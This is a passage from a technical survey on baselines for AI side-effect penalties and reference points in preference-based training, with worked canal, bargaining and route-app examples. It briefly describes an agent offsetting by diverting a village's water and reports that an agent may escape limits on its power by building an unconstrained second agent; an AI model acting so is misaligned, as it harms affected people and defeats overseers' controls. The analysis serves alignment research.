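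$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

The gridworld example from Marklund and colleagues shows how much the starting-state and no-action baselines can differ. Without the agent, the world is worth about 7.8, and $V^{\perp}$ is zero. If the world stayed as it was at the start, it would be worth only about 4.1. The difference comes from improvements that people would keep making on their own. An agent that achieved 6 would look beneficial measured against the starting state, but Marklund and colleagues would call it detrimental because people would have done better without it.

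Some work on language models that use software tools cites side-effect penalties only as background. For example, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training on examples of bad tool use.

### An agent that runs a canal

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a canal to keep boats moving. A village that draws its water from the canal got 100 units when the agent started work, and gets 90 after the agent's last action. If the agent had skipped only that action, the village would have got 95. If the agent had never acted, the village would now get 70, because a town upstream has begun to take its lawful share. An old agreement entitles the village to 120.

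The village's 90 units are a loss of 10 against the starting state, a gain of 20 against the inaction baseline, a loss of 5 against the stepwise baseline, and a loss of 30 against the entitlement. To see whether the choice of baseline affects what the agent does, suppose the agent has four options for its last move. Filling a lock for the boats earns 20 points and leaves the village with 90 units. Doing nothing earns 12 and leaves it with 95. Opening the village's sluice earns nothing and leaves it with 120. Diverting water into a side channel earns 5 and leaves it with 70. The agent loses one point for each unit by which the village's water deviates from the baseline.

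| Baseline | Village's water at the baseline | The 90 units count as | Best move if only losses count | Best move if all change counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | Loss of 10 | Fill the lock | Fill the lock |
| Inaction | 70 | Gain of 20 | Fill the lock | Divert the water |
| Stepwise inaction | 95 | Loss of 5 | Fill the lock | Fill the lock |
| Entitlement | 120 | Loss of 30 | Open the sluice | Open the sluice |

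With the inaction baseline and a penalty on all change, filling the lock scores $20 - 20 = 0$ and diverting the water scores $5 - 0 = 5$. The agent takes water away from the village because the village has more than it would have had without the agent. This is the same offsetting as in the vase example, except that it affects people. The agent opens the sluice only with the entitlement baseline, because the penalty of 30 for filling the lock exceeds the 20 points for the boats. If the penalty's weight were below two thirds, the agent would fill the lock with that baseline too.

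The stepwise loss of 5 covers only the last action, and the agent has already paid for the earlier ones. Let $W_k$ be the water the village would end up with if the agent took its first $k$ actions and then stopped. If it takes $n$ actions in all, $W_0$ is 70, $W_{n-1}$ is 95 and $W_n$ is 90. With rollouts that run to the end, action $k$ changes the village's supply by $W_k - W_{k-1}$, and the changes add up to

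$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (W_k - W_{k-1}) = W_n - W_0 = 20$$

The agent's earlier actions raised the village's supply by 25 units and its last one lowered it by 5, so the net gain is 20, the same as the gain measured from the inaction baseline. The stepwise and inaction baselines would agree on the total if gains offset equal losses, but side-effect penalties do not work that way. If only losses count, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for at least 5 units and the inaction baseline for none. If all change counts, the stepwise baseline penalizes it for at least 30 units and the inaction baseline for 20.

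### How far the parallel with economics goes

The starting-state baseline is another name for the status-quo baseline, and it has the same weakness when the world would have changed anyway. A canal agent that measures change from the starting level of 100 has a reason to stop an upstream town from taking its lawful share of water. US damage assessors avoid this problem by using as their baseline the condition a river would be in today if the spill had not happened.

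The inaction baseline matches the no-action baseline that US regulators use, and both depend on a forecast. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the gridworld, but regulators have no perfect model to forecast with. "No action" can also mean different things. Lindner and colleagues note that a world in which the agent sits idle can differ from one in which nobody ever installed it, because its presence alone may change things. Regulators face a similar problem when companies comply with a rule before it exists.

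The stepwise baseline has no close counterpart in regulation. It most resembles an equivalent variation recalculated from a new starting point at every decision, and it can give the same kind of misleading total. If nothing else is changing and the agent cuts the village from 100 to 80 and later restores it to 100, a stepwise penalty on losses records a loss of 20, even though the village ends where it began.

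The parallel with economics fails for improvements. In economics, a gain measured from the baseline counts in a project's favour. A truncated penalty ignores gains, which makes it an extreme form of loss aversion, and a penalty on all change treats gains as losses. The off-switch argument explains why a designer might want to penalise gains in the agent's own power, but it is no reason to penalise extra water for a village. A designer could avoid confusing the two by limiting the agent's power in one term and counting effects on people in another. The altruism experiments are a step in that direction.

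Most of the penalties also do not measure anyone's welfare. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can still bring about. If the agent shuts off the village's water but could turn it back on tomorrow, the undiscounted version records no loss, although the villagers go thirsty today. The measure also does not distinguish what people care about from what they do not, unless the designer adds weights. Naiff and Goel describe an agent whose actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of matter moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They also report that an agent may get around limits on its own power by building a second agent that the limits do not cover.

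None of the three baselines accounts for what anyone is entitled to. Part of the reason to penalise change is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an agent that leaves it alone will probably leave it in good order. Lindner and colleagues call this a coarse approximation. It is reasonable for vases in a living room, but in the canal example it treats the village's initial shortfall of 20 units as part of the good order, so an agent that preserves the starting state will preserve the shortfall.

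Some formal definitions of harm allow a better baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) lets the analyst choose the default action or policy for measuring harm, and warns that this need not be doing nothing. A default policy of honouring the agreement would give the village 120 units, if the canal holds enough water. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) goes further by including a default level of utility, which need not result from any action available to the agent. The designer still has to find out about the agreement and enter it, because simulating the canal's gates and water levels would not reveal what the village was promised.

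## Reference points in objectives learned from many people's preferences

The village's entitlement was on record before anyone built the canal agent, but when designers train an AI system on what people say they prefer, the data usually contain no baseline. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The designer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score that predicts these choices, and then trains a language model to produce answers with high scores.

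### Comparisons have no zero

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the chance that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. The chance is 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these chances, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the zero point of the model's scores is arbitrary for each question. A person's choices can show that she prefers one answer to another, but not whether either benefits her.

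The missing zero matters if the designer multiplies the scores, but not if the designer adds them, because a constant added to the scores raises every policy's total by the same amount. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each party, which can be a person or a group, and then choose one policy for everybody. One of their objectives multiplies the parties' rewards, which must be positive, so they add a constant $C_0$ to every reward. Comparison data cannot determine this constant because it cancels from every comparison. They note that different constants may lead to different best policies.

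Suppose an assistant has to answer Mei and Luis in the same style. Mei prefers short answers to medium ones 88% of the time, and Luis prefers medium to short 73% of the time. Short answers have learned scores of 3 for Mei and −1 for Luis, and medium answers have scores of 1 and 0. The objective adds a constant to each person's score and multiplies the results. With a constant of 2, short answers get $5 \times 1 = 5$ and medium ones get $3 \times 2 = 6$. With a constant of 10, short answers get $13 \times 9 = 117$ and medium ones get $11 \times 10 = 110$. Short answers score higher whenever the constant is above 3.

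A large constant makes both people look well off under every option. As the constant grows, the product protects the worse-off person less and eventually ranks the options as a plain sum would. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that methods of this kind depend strongly on the chosen welfare function. For Mei and Luis, changing the constant changes the result even when the welfare function stays the same.

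Zhong and colleagues also consider an objective that depends only on the worst-off party's score. Adding the same constant to everyone's scores cannot change how this objective ranks the options, but adding a different constant for each person could. Luis's choices don't show that his zero means the same as Mei's. If his true scores were all five points higher, Mei would be the worse off under either style, and the objective would switch from medium answers to short ones.

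A designer can set the reference point by asking people which answers fall below it. Some platforms that collect votes on pairs of answers let people reply that both are bad, which means that neither reached the voter's own threshold. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 17.0% of votes were "both bad". Their share has risen, and the study attributes to the voters whatever part of the rise it cannot explain by changes in prompts, models and the interface. If people's standards are rising, a reference point taken from these votes rises too, and the same answer can pass at one time and count as a failure later.

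Comparisons can also hide how much people gain or lose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. If each person makes a single comparison, the designer cannot tell an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences, because the votes are even in both cases. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. But these would reveal only differences in value, so the designer would still have to choose the zero point.

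### Bargaining over a fallback

Adding the constant $C_0$ to every score and then multiplying the results gives Nash's bargaining solution with a disagreement point of $-C_0$ for each party.

Suppose two parties have 10 units to split. If neither gets anything without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and Nash's solution maximises $x(10 - x)$, where $x$ is the first party's share. The answer is (5, 5). If the first party would get 4 without a deal, the disagreement point is (4, 0), and the solution maximises

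$$(x - 4)(10 - x)$$

which gives (7, 3). Each party receives its fallback plus half of the 6 units that remain. The first party gets two more units because of an alternative that it never has to use.

The fallback also determines who counts as harmed. A split of (3, 7) gives the first party a gain of 3 if the fallback is (0, 0), but a loss of 1 if the fallback is (4, 0). In the second case, Nash's solution rules out the split, however much the second party would gain.

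Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a designer must specify each agent's fallback and usually leaves it implicit. The paper also compares bargaining rules for two agents who share a pie, where the first agent's utility is its share and the second's is the square root of its share. If neither agent gets anything without a deal, Nash's solution gives the first agent 67% of the pie and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it 62%. The fallback can matter more than the choice of rule. If the second agent could get a quarter of the pie without a deal, Nash's solution would give the first agent only 41%.

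Recent papers set the fallback in different ways. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains agents to negotiate over a project and draws each party's minimum acceptable score at random, from 20–35% of the way up the party's range of possible scores in easy cases and from 55–70% in hard ones. Random minimums are a sensible way to vary the difficulty of an exercise, but they don't measure what real parties could fall back on. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the parties are competing training objectives, and the fallback is the approximate equilibrium they reach in an earlier, competitive phase. Applied to people, this method would reward whoever does best in unrestrained competition, such as a town that can take water before it reaches the next village.

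Learning utilities from comparisons causes a further problem for bargaining, because it can stretch one person's scale unevenly. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people must agree on a point between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and the second wants 1. Each person's disutility is the square of the distance from their favourite point, or 1 if they fail to agree. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both pick the midpoint. Squaring the first person's disutility again doesn't change her order of preference, but it moves Nash's solution to about 0.60 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to about 0.62, both further from what she wants.

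Gupta and colleagues propose a method that uses only each person's favourite point and the direction in which they would like to move. It picks the midpoint in both versions. But it takes each person's favourite point as the reference and ignores the fallback, so it can leave someone worse off than with no deal. If the first person could get 0.4 by walking away, the midpoint would be a loss to her.

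### Rescaling from 0 to 1

Another way to supply a zero is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1:

$$\tilde U_i(x) = \frac{U_i(x) - \min_y U_i(y)}{\max_y U_i(y) - \min_y U_i(y)}$$

This gives everyone a scale of the same length, which looks fair, but it makes the result depend on the worst option, even if nobody would ever choose it.

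Suppose the assistant is helping Mei and Luis choose a cleaning rota. Rota X is worth 10 to Mei and 7 to Luis, and rota Y is worth 8 to Mei and 10 to Luis. A third rota on the list is the worst for both of them.

| Third rota's value | Mei's rescaled X and Y | Luis's rescaled X and Y | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to Mei, 6 to Luis | 1 and 0.8 | 0.25 and 1 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 6 to Mei, 0 to Luis | 1 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

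Y wins with the first list and X with the second, although neither rota has changed. The division causes this reversal, since subtracting each person's minimum would not affect the ranking by itself. Adding a rota that Luis hates widens the range of his scale, so his preference for Y over X shrinks from 0.75 to 0.3. Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore weaken Luis's influence without changing X or Y.

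Multiplying the rescaled utilities still leaves the ranking dependent on the list. Y beats X by 0.8 to 0.25 with the first list, but X beats Y by 0.7 to 0.5 with the second. Stretching each person's scale does not affect the ranking by product, but rescaling also makes each person's worst option on the list their disagreement point. The designer can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of the scale independently of the list, as health economists do with death and good health.

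The list of options also matters when a designer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The alternatives are then the reference point. Suppose 60% of people rank answer A above B above C, while the other 40% rank B above C above A. If only A and B are on the list, A wins 60% of comparisons. If C is added, A still wins 60% on average, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now ranks above A.

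Language models make this worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. Each paraphrase of C would give B another easy win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the designer still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a reference point into the training loss of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs up or down, and does not need comparisons between answers.

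Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability that a fixed earlier version gives it. Then

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

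The loss is the average of $\lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ is the weight that applies to the answer, so minimizing it increases $v$. The score $r$ is positive if the answer has become more likely. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the answers the model would now give, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. $\beta$ controls how quickly $v$ levels off.

Suppose $\beta$ and both weights are 1, and training makes a desirable answer three times as likely, so $r$ is about 1.1. If the model has otherwise barely changed and $z_0$ is 0.1, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the model has drifted so much that $z_0$ is also 1.1, the value stays at 0.5, because making a good answer more likely raises the value only if the increase exceeds the model's general drift.

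This reference point describes the model rather than anyone's life. People's own reference points affect the labels earlier, when they decide whether to give an answer a thumbs down, and the formula takes those labels as given. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have said. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. They accept that the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are biased too, because recent examples come to mind most easily.

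KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, but by default it gives gains and losses the same weight of 1. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable answers carried between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, probably because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable answers more total weight. They chose the weights by performance, so their results don't show whether losses ought to count for more.

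They also tested removing the reference point $z_0$, which lowered the score from 53.5 to 49.5 on a test of mathematical word problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while two other scores hardly changed. So the reference point affects how capable the model becomes, but these tests don't measure whether it affects who benefits. The problem of the missing zero also arises in one of their theorems. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves people's comparisons and the best policy unchanged, but if the reference point stays fixed, it changes the size of the gains and losses.

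Later work has applied the formula to other problems. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends it to the separate steps of a mathematical argument, *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to suggest queries in on-device assistants, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for writing code. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adapts it to comparisons between answers.

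KTO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, but methods that train on fresh answers from the model itself tend to do better. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that fresh answers led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on instruction-following as fixed ones did, though a modified loss could close the gap when the fixed data were good enough. GRPO, a common method of this kind, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and measures each answer's reward relative to the group's average. An answer with a reward of 7 then counts as a loss among 8s and 9s and as a gain among 5s and 6s. Subtracting the average does not change the order of the answers to a prompt, but it makes the least harmful of several harmful answers count as a gain.

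### The unaided human

Some recent work measures gains relative to what people would achieve without the AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) say that a system achieves uplift if every type of user does better with it, on average, than alone. They study tools that narrow a list of options before the user picks one. In their example, only the best of three routes has any value to Alice. Alone, she picks it 90% of the time and otherwise takes route 2 by mistake. A map app that shows her only routes 1 and 3 prevents the mistake, so she always picks the best route.

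Suppose that 95 of every 100 users are like Alice. The other five are like Ben, whose best route is route 2 and who takes route 3 by mistake 10% of the time. The app cannot tell the two kinds of user apart.

| What the app shows | Alice finds her best route | Ben finds his best route | Successes per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no app) | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| Routes 1 and 3 | 100% | 0% | 95 |
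| Routes 1 and 2 | 90% | 100% | 90.5 |
| Routes 1 and 3 on 5% of trips, 1 and 2 on the rest | 90.5% | 95% | 90.7 |

Showing routes 1 and 3 gives the highest total but harms Ben, who did well on his own. Showing routes 1 and 2 harms nobody, but Alice gains nothing, so it does not achieve uplift. Only the random mixture helps both. Song and colleagues prove that maximising total welfare never requires randomness, but achieving uplift sometimes does.

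The 5% mixture is also Nash's solution, counting each type once, if both people's fallback is to travel without the app. If the app shows routes 1 and 3 on a share $p$ of trips, Alice gains $0.1p$ and Ben gains $0.1 - p$, and the product of their gains is largest when $p$ is 0.05. If the fallback were instead never finding the best route, the product would be $(0.9 + 0.1p)(1 - p)$, which is largest when $p$ is zero. The app would then always show routes 1 and 2, and Alice would do no better than without the app.

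The unaided human is a no-action baseline that the app can change. If years of relying on the app reduced both people's unaided success to 60%, the app could let Ben's aided success fall almost to 60% and still achieve uplift. To prevent this, a designer could measure people's unaided success before they start using the app and keep that figure as the baseline.

### The best possible policy

Halpern and colleagues use a more demanding comparison, with the policy that would produce the most total welfare. They define distortion as the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the comparisons:

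$$\text{distortion}(\pi) = \sup_{r} \frac{\max_{\pi'} W_r(\pi')}{W_r(\pi)}$$

Here $r$ runs over all the sets of individual rewards that could have produced the data, and $W_r(\pi)$ is average welfare under policy $\pi$. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and others that the distortion of standard reward learning, with no limit on how far the model may drift, grows at least in proportion to how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. Another method, which trains a model to at least match any rival in comparisons, cuts the distortion by about half, and no method does better when each person makes one comparison.

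Distortion measures a loss to the population as a whole. If the app's designer knew everyone's utilities, always showing routes 1 and 3 would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though Ben is worse off. The same policy fails when the baseline is the unaided human, because that comparison counts Ben's loss.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set, which Halpern and colleagues fix by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the data fit two cases, with a best achievable welfare of 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second. One method achieves 0.1 and 0.9 in these cases, and another achieves 0.2 and 0.6. Their worst ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the second method looks better. Adding one point to everyone's rewards would not change the comparisons people make, but the worst ratios would become 1.09 and 1.19, and the first method would look better.

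### A coin toss, and how far papers test their baselines

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to what she would get if the model chose between two answers by coin toss. They look for the policy with the highest total welfare that leaves nobody below a chosen floor. One floor is what each person would get from the coin toss. Another is what each person would get if the model answered every question as a randomly chosen participant would like, which resembles the equal share that economists use in fair division. A third lets people lose up to a set fraction of the most they could have gained, and a fourth is the highest level that the worst-off person can reach.

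Three levels of floor were tested on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Without a floor, some people were worse off under both the welfare-maximising policy and standard RLHF than under the coin toss. The floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this fall came from a small number of people whose protection lowered welfare for everyone else.

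This is the closest any of these papers comes to testing how sensitive its results are to the baseline. But the test only changes how much harm the policy may do. It still measures harm relative to a coin toss, a choice that Wojtowicz and colleagues do not defend. Suppose last year's model gave a woman the answer she preferred 80% of the time, and its replacement does so 60% of the time. She is worse off than under the status quo, but a floor at the coin toss would allow the change because 60% is still better than 50%.

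Zhong and colleagues warn that their constant can affect the outcome, but they treat it as given in their guarantees. Its effect would be easy to test because the constant is not used in learning from the comparisons. A designer could keep the learned scores and repeat only the final choice of policy with several constants. For Mei and Luis, this would show that medium answers win only when the constant is below 3. To choose between a constant of 2 and one of 10, the designer would need to find out how badly short answers serve Luis, which cannot be learned from his comparisons.
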